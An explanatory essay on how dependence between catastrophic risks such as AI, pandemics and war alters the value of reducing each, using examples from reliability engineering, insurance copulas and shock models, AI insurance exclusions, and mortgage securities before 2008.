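Humanity may be able to survive some catastrophes if they happen separately, but not if they happen together. For example, a war might destroy the hospitals and factories that would have let people survive a pandemic. If humanity dies out only when both happen, the total risk is j. Removing either catastrophe prevents the combination, so each removal is worth j.

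With made-up probabilities of 10 percent for such a war and 5 percent for such a pandemic, total risk is 0.5 percent if the two are independent and 5 percent if the pandemic happens only when the war does. That much overlap would make removing either one ten times as valuable. When either catastrophe was terminal by itself, the same overlap halved the value of removing the larger risk and eliminated the value of removing the smaller.

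In engineering, a series system fails when any component fails, and a parallel system fails only when every component fails. Miziuła and Navarro give the general result that, for components of fixed reliability, stronger positive dependence makes a series system more reliable and a parallel system less reliable. The danger for parallel systems is familiar in nuclear power, where plants have duplicate safety equipment so that one failure does no harm. According to *Issue 145*, from the American nuclear regulator (NRC), failures with a common cause can be a major reason highly redundant systems fail.

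The structure also affects which risk to work on. Rausand shows that a small improvement helps most in the weakest component of a series system but in the strongest component of a parallel one. If the risks are independent and either catastrophe alone is terminal, a point off the 10 percent war risk reduces the terminal risk by 0.95 points, and a point off the 5 percent pandemic risk reduces it by 0.90. If only both together are terminal, the reductions are 0.05 and 0.10 points. A point off the pandemic risk is then worth twice as much, because it helps only if the war happens, and the war is the likelier of the two. Completely removing either risk is worth the same in this case, because both catastrophes must happen for the outcome to be terminal.

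So whether overlap is good depends on what people want to avoid. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) consider two people, one with a 50 percent chance of dying and the other with a 25 percent chance.

| Overlap between the deaths | Neither dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Independence | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
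| Largest possible | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row. Bernard and colleagues call the bottom row the most catastrophic because it concentrates the deaths. A government averse to catastrophe would consider two deaths at once more than twice as bad as one. But if either death alone would end humanity, the bottom row would be the best of the three, since it has the highest chance that nobody dies.

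Some measures change the chance that two catastrophes both happen, as well as the chance of each. Bernard and colleagues use the example of a better car navigation system, which could even out the risks that different drivers face but might have a bug that crashes every car on the same day. Suppose a shared AI warning system cuts the risk of war from 10 to 8 percent and the risk of a pandemic from 5 to 4 percent. Because it can fail to prevent both at once, it raises the chance of both from 0.5 to 2 percent. If either catastrophe alone is terminal, total risk falls from 14.5 to 10 percent. If only the two together are terminal, total risk quadruples, even though each catastrophe is less likely.

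### Why correlation is not enough

Correlation is the usual summary of dependence. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent events. Bernard and colleagues give the formula that links it to the joint probability, in which r is the correlation:

j = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For two terminal risks of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the worth of removing either by a fifth, compared with independence. When the risks differ in size, the same correlation lowers the worth of removing the smaller one by a larger proportion. If the AI risk is 10 percent and the pandemic risk is 5 percent, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the worth of removing the AI risk by 14 percent, from 9.5 to 8.2 percentage points, and the worth of removing the pandemic risk by 29 percent, from 4.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

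A correlation can also look weak when the dependence is as strong as possible. Bernard and colleagues show that the probabilities of two events limit how correlated they can be, and that the correlation can range from −1 to 1 only if both probabilities are 50 percent. For risks of 10 and 5 percent, it must lie between about −0.08 and 0.69. For risks of 10 percent and 1 in 1,000, which are Ord's 2020 estimates for AI and nuclear war, it can't exceed 0.095. At that maximum, a terminal nuclear war would happen only in worlds where AI would have ended humanity anyway, so removing the nuclear risk would be worth nothing, even though most people would call the correlation negligible.

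With three or more risks, knowing the correlation between every pair may not be enough to work out what reducing one of them is worth. Bernard and colleagues describe three people who each have a 50 percent chance of dying. Every pair of deaths is uncorrelated, but the three deaths are not independent, because there is a 25 percent chance that nobody dies and a 75 percent chance that exactly two people do. If these were three terminal risks instead, the total risk would be 75 percent. Removing one would leave two independent risks, and their total would also be 75 percent. The removal would be worth nothing, because whenever that catastrophe happens, one of the others happens too.

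Reversing every outcome gives a 25 percent chance of all three catastrophes and a 75 percent chance of exactly one. Each risk is still 50 percent and each pair is still uncorrelated, but total risk is 100 percent and removing one risk is worth 25 percentage points. If the three were fully independent, removing one would be worth 12.5 points. These cases all have the same individual probabilities and pairwise correlations, so nobody could use those figures to tell them apart. The possible values vary much less when the risks are smaller. If each of three pairwise uncorrelated risks is 10 percent, removing one is worth between 8 and 9 points.

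Ord's list of 11 risks has 55 pairs that could overlap, as well as larger groups. According to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, finding the tightest possible range for total risk when only some overlaps are known is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A computer could still handle 11 risks, which have only 2,048 possible combinations. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how much the risks overlap.

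### Risk factors

Correlation also doesn't establish what causes what, which matters most when one of the catastrophes is survivable. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of a great-power war that humanity would survive. The chance of a terminal AI catastrophe is 15 percent if the war happens and 8 percent if it doesn't. The overall AI risk is then 0.2 × 15 plus 0.8 × 8, or 9.4 percent.

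If the war itself causes the difference, preventing it lowers the AI risk to 8 percent. The reduction is 1.4 percentage points, the 20 percent chance of war multiplied by the 7 points that war adds. That is about 15 percent of the AI risk, even though the correlation between the two events is only about 0.1. But lowering the chance of war by one point lowers the AI risk by only 0.07 points. If AI is the only terminal risk, the chance of war would have to fall by more than 14 points to do as much good as lowering the AI risk directly by one point.

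The same calculation can give a negative result. If war made an AI catastrophe less likely, perhaps by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, preventing the war would raise total risk. If AI risk were 5 percent after a war and 10 percent otherwise, the increase would be one percentage point. This wouldn't make war desirable, because total risk doesn't count the people the war would kill.

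Ord made his estimate for great-power war in *The Precipice* by asking how much of the total risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other this century. He guessed about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points of his one-in-six total. But knowing that no war will happen is different from preventing one, because the knowledge would also be evidence that governments were cooperating well. Some of the risk might disappear for that reason, even if war itself made no difference.

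In the made-up example, a common cause could produce the same figures. Suppose there is a 24 percent chance that international cooperation breaks down. The chance of war is two-thirds if it does and about 5 percent if it doesn't. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 17 percent after a breakdown and 7 percent otherwise, whether or not there is a war. The overall chance of war is again 20 percent, and the AI risk is 15 percent in worlds with a war and 8 percent in worlds without one.

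In this version, preventing the war would not lower the AI risk if cooperation still broke down. Preventing the breakdown would lower it by 2.4 points, from 9.4 to 7 percent. Someone who knew exactly how often war and AI catastrophe coincide still could not tell from that whether preventing war would lower the AI risk by 1.4 points or not at all.

### Common causes

A common cause can also raise two terminal risks at once. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that international cooperation has a 30 percent chance of breaking down, and that the AI and pandemic risks are independent apart from this shared cause.

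| | With a breakdown | Without a breakdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 20% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Terminal pandemic | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| At least one of them | 28% | 6.9% | 13.2% |

Preventing the breakdown would lower total risk by 6.3 percentage points, from 13.2 to 6.9 percent. That is more than the 3.7 points from eliminating the pandemic risk, but less than the 8.8 points from eliminating the AI risk. A list of terminal risks would omit the breakdown because it doesn't kill anyone by itself.

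An analyst who looked only at the overlap would probably miss it too. The correlation between the two catastrophes is about 0.04, and wrongly assuming independence would put total risk at 13.5 percent instead of the true 13.2. That error hardly matters for estimating total risk, but an analyst who assumed independence when choosing what to work on would overlook a measure that would roughly halve the risk.

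That gain comes from making each catastrophe less likely. Preventing the breakdown lowers the AI risk by 4.5 points and the pandemic risk by 2.4 points, a total of 6.9. Some of those reductions overlap in worlds where both catastrophes would have happened and preventing only one would have saved nobody. Counting the overlap only once lowers the total by about 0.6 points.

Whether the common cause deserves priority depends on how easily people can change it. Lowering the probability of a breakdown by one point lowers total risk by about 0.21 points. Lowering the AI risk by one point, spread evenly over the scenarios in which an AI catastrophe occurs, lowers total risk by about 0.93 points. To deserve priority, work on cooperation would therefore have to lower the chance of a breakdown by more than four points for every point the same effort could take off the AI risk.

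People who can't prevent a breakdown in cooperation might still weaken its effects. If AI developers adopted safeguards that kept the AI risk at 5 percent even when cooperation failed, total risk would fall by about 4 points, nearly two-thirds of the gain from preventing the breakdown. The two approaches partly substitute for each other, since these safeguards add nothing once cooperation is secure. Securing cooperation also lowers the value of removing the AI risk entirely, from 8.8 points to 4.9.

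## How do insurers model losses that strike together?

An insurer that covers thousands of buildings can pay for scattered fires, but it may go bankrupt if one hurricane damages them all. Insurers have therefore developed several ways to estimate how often large losses coincide. The value of reducing one risk among several also depends on how likely the catastrophes are to coincide. Insurers' methods are more applicable here than their numbers, because the catastrophes they model, such as storms and earthquakes, are survivable and far smaller than a great-power war or an AI misalignment catastrophe.

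### Catalogues of simulated events

For natural disasters, insurers mostly use catastrophe models. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, describes their four parts. The hazard part is a catalogue of simulated events, with the frequency, strength and location of each. The exposure part lists what the insurer covers and where it is. The vulnerability part converts the strength of an event at each location into damage, and the financial part applies deductibles and limits to calculate what the insurer pays.

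Modellers calculate what every policy would pay for every simulated event and add up the payments for each simulated year. They then draw a curve showing the yearly chance of exceeding any given loss. One version uses the loss from each year's largest single event, and another uses each year's total. A loss with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in a year has a return period of 100 years.

In a made-up example, an insurer covers two towns, and three independent events can damage them.

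| Event | Chance per year | Loss in East | Loss in West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1% | $50 million | $50 million |
| River flood | 2% | $50 million | None |
| Wildfire | 2% | None | $50 million |

Each town suffers damage in about 3 percent of years. If the towns' losses were independent, both would suffer damage in the same year about once in 1,100 years. In the catalogue, this happens about once in 96 years, almost entirely because of the hurricane. Nobody had to estimate a correlation, because the dependence comes from one event hitting many policies.

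To apply this to larger dangers, an analyst could replace the towns with a terminal AI catastrophe and a terminal pandemic, and the hurricane with a common cause such as a breakdown of international cooperation. The analyst could then find the value of preventing each cause by deleting its row from the catalogue and running the model again. In the town example, deleting the hurricane means that both towns would suffer damage in the same year only once in 2,500 years.

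The rows of such a catalogue are hard to fill in for AI risk, because insurers have long records of storms and engineering data on how buildings fail, but nothing similar for an AI takeover. Assa notes that shifting hazards and fast-changing exposure already make some natural risks hard to insure. AI systems change much faster than those risks do. A catalogue also leaves out any cause its makers did not think of.

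### Shared shocks

The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proposed a simpler model in 1967. Three kinds of shock hit a two-component system at random, independently of each other. One kind destroys only the first component, another destroys only the second, and a shared shock destroys both at once. If shocks of one kind arrive at an average rate of r per century, the chance that none arrives in a century is e^(−r).

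Suppose, with made-up rates, that shocks causing only an AI catastrophe arrive 0.08 times per century on average, shocks causing only a pandemic 0.03 times, and shocks causing both 0.02 times. The total rate is then 0.10 for AI catastrophes and 0.05 for pandemics, so the chance of at least one in a century is 9.5 percent for AI catastrophes and 4.9 percent for pandemics. The chance of both is 2.2 percent, nearly five times what it would be if they were independent.

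| Shocks removed | Total risk if either catastrophe is terminal | Total risk if only both together are terminal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 2.20% |
| AI only | 4.9% | 1.98% |
| Pandemic only | 9.5% | 1.98% |
| Shared | 10.4% | 0.23% |

If either catastrophe alone would end humanity, lowering any of the three rates by 0.01 lowers total risk by the same 0.88 percentage points. A shared shock raises the probability of each catastrophe, but humanity can end only once, so preventing that shock is worth no more than preventing an equally frequent shock that causes one catastrophe. But if humanity would die out only when both catastrophes happen, removing the shared shocks eliminates about nine-tenths of the risk, while removing either of the other kinds eliminates only a tenth.

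The model assumes that every shared shock causes both catastrophes and that the rates never change. A war would probably raise the chance of each catastrophe without guaranteeing either, and the danger from AI probably depends on how capable the systems are. Modellers can allow for both, but each refinement adds another number to estimate.

### Copulas

Catalogues and shock models both need a list of causes. A copula describes dependence without one. It is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution, and it rests on a theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959. As Ismail, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *A two-component copula with links to insurance*, set it out, any joint distribution of two losses can be written as

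H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here F(x) is the chance that the first loss is at most x, G(y) is the chance that the second is at most y, and H(x, y) is the chance that both hold. F and G turn each loss into a percentile, and the copula C describes how the percentiles are related. Hu and O'Hagan (2021) explain in *Copula Averaging for Tail Dependence in Insurance Claims Data* that copulas are practical because actuaries often already have good models of each type of loss, and a copula lets them keep those models and add the dependence afterwards.

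The Gaussian copula, one of the most common in insurance, takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. To simulate a year, a modeller draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation, one for each of two lines of business, converts each number into its percentile, and looks up that line's loss at that percentile. With the t copula, the modeller also divides both numbers by the same random factor before converting them. Occasionally this factor is very small, which makes both numbers extreme at once. This happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom is lower.

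The two copulas can look similar in ordinary years but differ greatly in the worst ones. The table gives the chance that the second loss is among its worst outcomes when the first is too. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| | Worst 1 in 20 | Worst 1 in 100 | Worst 1 in 200 | Worst 1 in 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
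| Gaussian copula | 24% | 13% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| t copula | 34% | 29% | 28% | 26% | 25% |

The last column is the coefficient of tail dependence, the value that this chance approaches as the threshold becomes more extreme. For a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.5, if the first number is x, the second averages half of x, with a standard deviation of 0.87. To be as extreme as the first, it must exceed its average by half of x. That is a little over one standard deviation when x is 2 and 2.3 when x is 4. The required deviation keeps growing with x, so the chance that the second number is as extreme as the first falls toward zero.

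Most extreme values in the t copula occur because the shared factor is small, which stretches the other number too, so the link persists however far into the tail one looks. With four degrees of freedom, the tail dependence is about 8 percent even when the correlation is zero. Two uncorrelated losses can therefore reach their extremes together more often than independent losses would.

Ismail and colleagues consider the Gaussian copula unsuited to insurance because it is inaccurate for the once-in-200-years losses that regulators care about. They instead model each company's loss as a common factor, such as the state of the economy, multiplied by a factor specific to the company. But they give the company factors a distribution with a much heavier tail than the common one, so the very largest losses come mostly from the company factors. The coefficient of tail dependence is therefore zero,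 as it is under the Gaussian copula.

A common cause doesn't guarantee that the most extreme losses will coincide. Poor international cooperation might link moderate pandemics to moderate AI failures without linking the worst ones, if the deadliest pandemics are severe because of the pathogen and the worst AI failures are severe because of the AI system.

Caps on individual losses also protect insurers less when extremes coincide. Assa simulated frost insurance in three regions, using contracts that pay a capped amount when a weather measurement crosses a threshold. The caps shielded the insurer from the rarest and largest losses, except when the regions suffered their extremes together. The capped payments then added up to large losses for the insurer. Assa points out that a model based on correlation alone would miss this.

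Estimating tail dependence is hard even with plenty of claims data. Hu and O'Hagan report that the usual estimates vary widely and are often too high when the true value is small or zero. To address this, they fit several copulas and average the results, weighting better-fitting ones more heavily. This makes the estimate more stable, but the method still requires records of both losses, which nobody has for terminal catastrophes.

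### When each catastrophe either happens or doesn't

An analyst who asks only whether each of two catastrophes happens needs just one value of the copula, the chance that neither happens. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent and a pandemic 5 percent. The value needed is then C(0.90, 0.95). If it is 87 percent, total risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe, is 13 percent, and the chance of both is 10 + 5 − 13, or 2 percent. Any copula with the same value at that point gives the same answer, even if it differs elsewhere, including in the extremes.

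Under Sklar's theorem, as Ismail and colleagues state it, the copula is unique only when both distributions are continuous. A yes-or-no event has just two possible outcomes, so its distribution is not continuous. An analyst who already knows the joint probability of two such events gains nothing by choosing between a Gaussian and a t copula.

The choice of copula does matter if the analyst doesn't know the joint probability and uses the copula to estimate it. For two catastrophes that each have a probability of 1 percent, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 0.13 percent with the Gaussian copula and 0.29 percent with the t copula above. An analyst who chose the Gaussian copula out of habit would more than halve the estimate without any evidence for the lower figure.

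The shape of a copula matters again when severity varies. A war or a pandemic might kill a million people or a billion. If humanity could survive any war or pandemic alone but not an extreme case of both, total risk would depend on how often the extremes coincide. Even if an analyst adjusted the two copulas to give the same probability that both disasters reach their 1-in-20 level, the t copula would give a far higher probability than the other that both reach their 1-in-1,000 level.

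The shape also matters with more than two risks. An analyst would need 2,036 numbers, in addition to the 11 marginal probabilities, to describe every possible overlap among the 11 risks on Ord's list. A Gaussian copula derives these 2,036 numbers from 55 correlations between pairs, but it sets the overlaps among three or more risks by assumption. The previous section gave cases where those overlaps determine whether removing a risk has any value.

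### Small correlations that add up

A correlation that is negligible between two policies can be important between two large groups of policies. Roger Cooke and Carolyn Kousky, who study the economics of disasters, have warned insurers about this. If every policy has the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the correlation between the total losses of two separate groups of n policies is

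nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.01 between individual policies, the results are as follows.

| Policies in each group | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |

As an insurer adds policies, their individual variations cancel out, but the small part they share accumulates and limits how much safety the insurer can gain by growing. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026), which applies insurance methods to the pricing of AI subscriptions, gives the standard result that, for independent customers, the spread of the total loss relative to its average shrinks with the square root of the number of customers. With 10,000 independent customers, this relative spread is a hundredth of what it is for one. If the losses of every pair of customers have a correlation of 0.01, the relative spread never falls below a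 tenth of the one-customer level, however many customers sign up.

Someone looking for such a small correlation would probably miss it, because it takes roughly 38,000 pairs of observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero by the usual statistical standard. Two AI systems might fail almost independently in every test that engineers can run, while the total damage from thousands of such systems in one industry rises and falls with the total in another. The formula applies to sums, such as total damage or the number of accidents. It doesn't give the chance of at least one terminal catastrophe, because no further losses can be added after the first.

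### How much each risk adds to the worst losses

Insurers hold capital to pay claims in very bad years, and they need to know which parts of the business require that capital. They start by measuring how large losses could be in a bad year. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, defines the two most common measures. Value at risk is a threshold that losses stay below with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining 1 percent of cases, so unlike value at risk, it reflects how large losses are beyond the threshold.

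To divide expected shortfall among lines of business, the insurer simulates many years, selects the 1 percent with the largest total losses, and averages each line's loss in those years. The figures below are made up and are in millions of dollars.

| Line of business | Average loss per year | Average loss in the line's own worst 1% of years | Average loss in the company's worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
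| Homes | 10 | 125 | 120 |
| Business interruption | 4 | 90 | 60 |
| Cars | 18 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 240 | 200 |

Car insurance accounts for more than half of the losses in an average year but only a tenth of the losses in the worst years, because a hurricane destroys houses and closes businesses but doesn't cause many more collisions. The company needs less capital than three separate insurers would, because the three lines of insurance don't all have their worst years together. The last column also shows the effect of small changes. For example, shrinking home insurance by 1 percent would reduce the company's expected shortfall by about $1.2 million.

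This is the closest insurance counterpart to the value of reducing one risk, since it credits each line with its effect on the total. But an insurer's shares must add up to the whole, and the values of removing each terminal risk usually don't. In the earlier example where a pandemic strikes only in worlds that AI would have destroyed anyway, total risk is 10 percent, but removing the AI risk is worth 5 points and removing the pandemic risk is worth nothing, which leaves 5 points credited to neither.

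One could split those 5 points equally, attributing 7.5 points of the risk to AI and 2.5 to pandemics. The shares would add up to 10 and might be a fair way to divide blame. But they would be a misleading guide to action, because work on pandemics alone could not reduce the risk by 2.5 points.

### Scenarios where data are missing

When insurers have too few records to fit a distribution, they often write scenarios instead. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has done this with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies for several threats to the world economy. Lloyd's says in *Building global resilience against systemic risk* that the scenarios estimate losses in 107 countries at three levels of severity. The team assigns each level a probability of occurring within five years and multiplies the loss by that probability.

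*Lloyd’s human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) gives five-year losses from a future pandemic, ranging from $7.3 trillion in the mildest version to $41.7 trillion in the most extreme. The probability-weighted average is $13.6 trillion. The expected loss falls to $396 billion after accounting for the chance that no such pandemic happens, which implies that one has about a 3 percent chance of happening in five years. Lloyd's puts the average loss from a cyber-attack on a major payment system at $3.5 trillion.

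The model in Lloyd's *Research methodology* handles dependence between places differently for different threats. For a threat that spreads, such as a pandemic, it adds up the losses of countries and regions to get a global figure. For volcanic eruptions, it treats each country's loss as the result of a separate event and doesn't assume that several large volcanoes erupt at once.

Dependence between threats is harder to include. An analyst can add the expected losses from a pandemic and a cyber-attack even if the two are dependent, as long as neither makes the other more costly. But two separate scenarios aren't enough to work out the chance that both happen in the same five years. An analyst concerned with AI could write a combined scenario, in which governments at war deploy AI systems without testing them, and ask experts to estimate its probability. This would at least make the assumption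 about overlap visible. Lloyd's values scenarios for exploring plausible futures rather than for accurate prediction, and inventing a probability for the combined scenario would be no more accurate than inventing the correlation in a copula.

### A trial with AI

Perrier proposes measuring how AI changes the risk of a whole process by splitting the process into stages, giving each stage one distribution of outcomes with AI and another without, linking the stages with copulas, and simulating the total. Because data on AI failures is scarce, Perrier borrows "lookalike" distributions from older technology. For a warehouse robot, that means starting with the record of conventional machines, adding a small chance of an extreme failure, and updating the result as evidence comes in.

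The worked example is a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The table shows the results, in abstract units of cost or delay, when a Gaussian copula links the stages.

| | No AI | AI in the warehouse only | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |

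Using AI everywhere lowers the average loss and the value at risk but raises the expected shortfall by a quarter. A manager who looked only at the value at risk, the 95 percent threshold, would conclude that AI had made the business safer, even though losses on its worst days had grown.

Perrier also links the stages with a Markov chain, in which the process moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and the chance of each move depends on the current state. In this version, full use of AI raises all three measures, with expected shortfall rising from 130 to 211. A Markov chain is better suited than a copula to questions about prevention because it represents one failure leading to another, while a copula represents only their tendency to occur together.

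These results illustrate the method but aren't evidence about AI, because Perrier made up the scenario and assumed the rare extreme failures that produce the worse tail. One assumption also seems mistaken, since the supposedly extreme forecasting errors are smaller than routine ones. They average 3.74, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The Gaussian copula is a poor choice for studying AI failures that strike several stages at once, because it has no tail dependence.

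The larger obstacle to using loss data from similar risks to model catastrophes is that there are too few actual catastrophes to update the borrowed distribution. A warehouse can log thousands of robot failures and correct its distribution, but nobody can correct an estimate of a terminal AI catastrophe by observing a few.

### How insurers treat losses from AI

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by seeking permission to exclude it from their policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* covers early requests by large American companies, including WR Berkley's proposal to exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests, according to the think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to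 Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three model clauses that many insurers can use to exclude AI risks from commercial liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. How widely insurers will use the clauses won't be clear until customers renew their policies. AIG, a large insurer, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

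Most policies currently don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions would also cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

A main reason for the retreat is that insurers fear many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. He called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Thousands of unrelated businesses now use the same few AI models, so one defect could harm all of them.

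Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the loss will exceed $25 million less than once in 50,000 years. If every claim comes from the failure of one shared AI model, the expected loss is still $10 million, but once in 1,000 years the insurer will owe $10 billion. The basic premium is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

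AI developers also struggle to find enough insurance. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it could face. Anthropic warned in its 2026 IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

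Exclusions are weak evidence about how strongly AI losses are correlated, because insurers have other reasons to exclude those losses. American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and insurers often can't tell how their customers use the technology. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable and found that generative AI fails three parts. CSIS, which reports this assessment, gives two inconsistent lists of the three parts. Both lists include the maximum possible loss, which depends partly on correlation, and the insurer's lack of information, which is unrelated to correlation.

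Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not cover large correlated losses. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a pool for terrorism in 1993. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI. It could pay only for catastrophes that leave survivors to compensate.

Insurance might still lower the chance of a terminal catastrophe by changing behaviour. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, partly because insurers would then examine their safety measures. Fire insurers influenced building codes this way. But the incentive to improve safety is weaker for the largest dangers. If an insurer would lose $300 million whether an accident killed a thousand people or everyone, and the two were equally likely, it would have no financial reason to charge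 more to cover the second.

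## Where has assuming independence failed?

Banks, nuclear engineers and insurers have all assumed that failures would be independent, or nearly so, and then seen them happen together. Examples include mortgage securities before 2008, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These disasters were survivable and far smaller than the catastrophes on Ord's list, so it is not obvious that their lessons apply to terminal risks.

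### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before 2008, American banks turned risky home loans into securities that rating agencies considered almost free of risk. They pooled the loans and sold investors different claims on the pool, known as tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give an example with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting and otherwise pay $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, and the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together,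 the senior claim fails 10 percent of the time, so it is no safer than either bond.

The junior claim is harder to sell because it fails 19 percent of the time, even if defaults are independent. But the bank can pool it with the junior claim on another pair of bonds and divide the payments into senior and junior claims again. If all four bonds default independently, the new senior claim fails only 3.6 percent of the time.

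Bankers call securities of this kind collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The most damaging ones were built from tranches of mortgage securities, so the loans had gone through the process twice. According to *The CDO Machine*, by the American government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), banks had trouble selling tranches rated BBB, which is near the bottom of the range that cautious investors accept. They therefore repackaged these tranches into CDOs, and the agencies rated most of the result AAA, the top grade.

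The credit rating agencies assumed some correlation between mortgage securities. Standard & Poor's rating software, released in 2001, used a correlation of 0.3 between securities of the same type, the same as for companies in the same industry. The agency had little data on how mortgage securities fail, so it chose the figure largely by judgement. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies believed that if one security went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

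Their models belonged to the Gaussian copula family, whose history MacKenzie and Spears (2013) trace in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*. Oldrich Vasicek developed the first version between 1987 and 1991 to measure the risk of a pool of company loans. In 2000 David Li published a version that also covered when each borrower would default, and journalists later blamed this formula for the crisis. Li took the idea from research on annuities for married couples. Insurers usually priced these as if the deaths of husband and wife were independent, although losing a spouse can raise a person's own risk of dying. The research dropped that assumption, which lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent.

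### Why the mortgages failed together

Early CDOs held a mixture of debts, including aircraft leases and mobile-home loans. When several of these performed badly, many in the industry concluded that managers could not be experts in so many fields. The FCIC recounts that they switched to mortgages, which seemed more stable. The switch removed much of the variety that had justified assuming a low correlation between the debts.

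The agencies still gave CDOs credit for buying mortgage securities from different issuers. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, explain why this did so little to spread risk. The agencies also rewarded each issuer for spreading its own loans across the country, so the securities all held similar mixtures. Holding two banks' securities would have spread the risk if one bank's loans had come from the Northeast and the other's from California. Issuers also sold the loans soon after making them, so each security contained loans of about the same age. A national fall in house prices would therefore hurt all of these securities, even though a local slump would hardly affect any of them.

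The second round of slicing made this much more dangerous. In early 2007, forecasters expected pools of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) to lose 3 to 5 percent of their value. According to Cordell and colleagues, the AAA tranches of these pools were safe until losses reached about 23 percent, or five to eight times the forecast. The BBB tranches would be worthless if losses reached 8 percent.

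A CDO made of BBB tranches had a cushion of about 25 percent under its own AAA tranches, which made them look safe. But the cushion helped only if some of the BBB tranches survived when others failed. If they all failed together, mortgage losses of 8 percent, only about twice the expected loss, would wipe out the whole CDO, including its AAA tranches.

Standard & Poor's had estimated that a CDO tranche with its top rating had a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. By its own later figures, about 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted share. Cordell and colleagues estimate that investors would lose $420 billion on the $641 billion of CDOs of this type issued between 1999 and 2007. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS were among the biggest losers because they had believed their own models and kept many of the supposedly safest tranches. Deception of the buyers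 therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### How much of the error was about correlation?

Some of the error came from underestimating each loan's own chance of default. Coval and colleagues separated this mistake from errors about correlation by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. They divided each pool into three tranches, combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool, and divided that into three too. The new middle tranche earned an AAA rating.

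Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the expected payment on this tranche by 25 percent. Raising each bond's chance of default from 5 to 10 percent instead reduced it by 50 percent, and an increase to only 7.5 percent lowered the rating from AAA to the lowest investment grade. These results depend on the sizes of the changes, but they show that the wrong marginal probabilities could do as much harm as the wrong correlation.

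Failing to account for a fall in house prices could cause both mistakes. The agencies' records of subprime defaults came from years when house prices rose almost continuously. A borrower who lost a job could usually sell the house and repay the loan, so defaults were rare and seemed mostly unrelated. According to an investment firm that questioned the rating agency Fitch in 2007, Fitch's model assumed that prices would keep rising.

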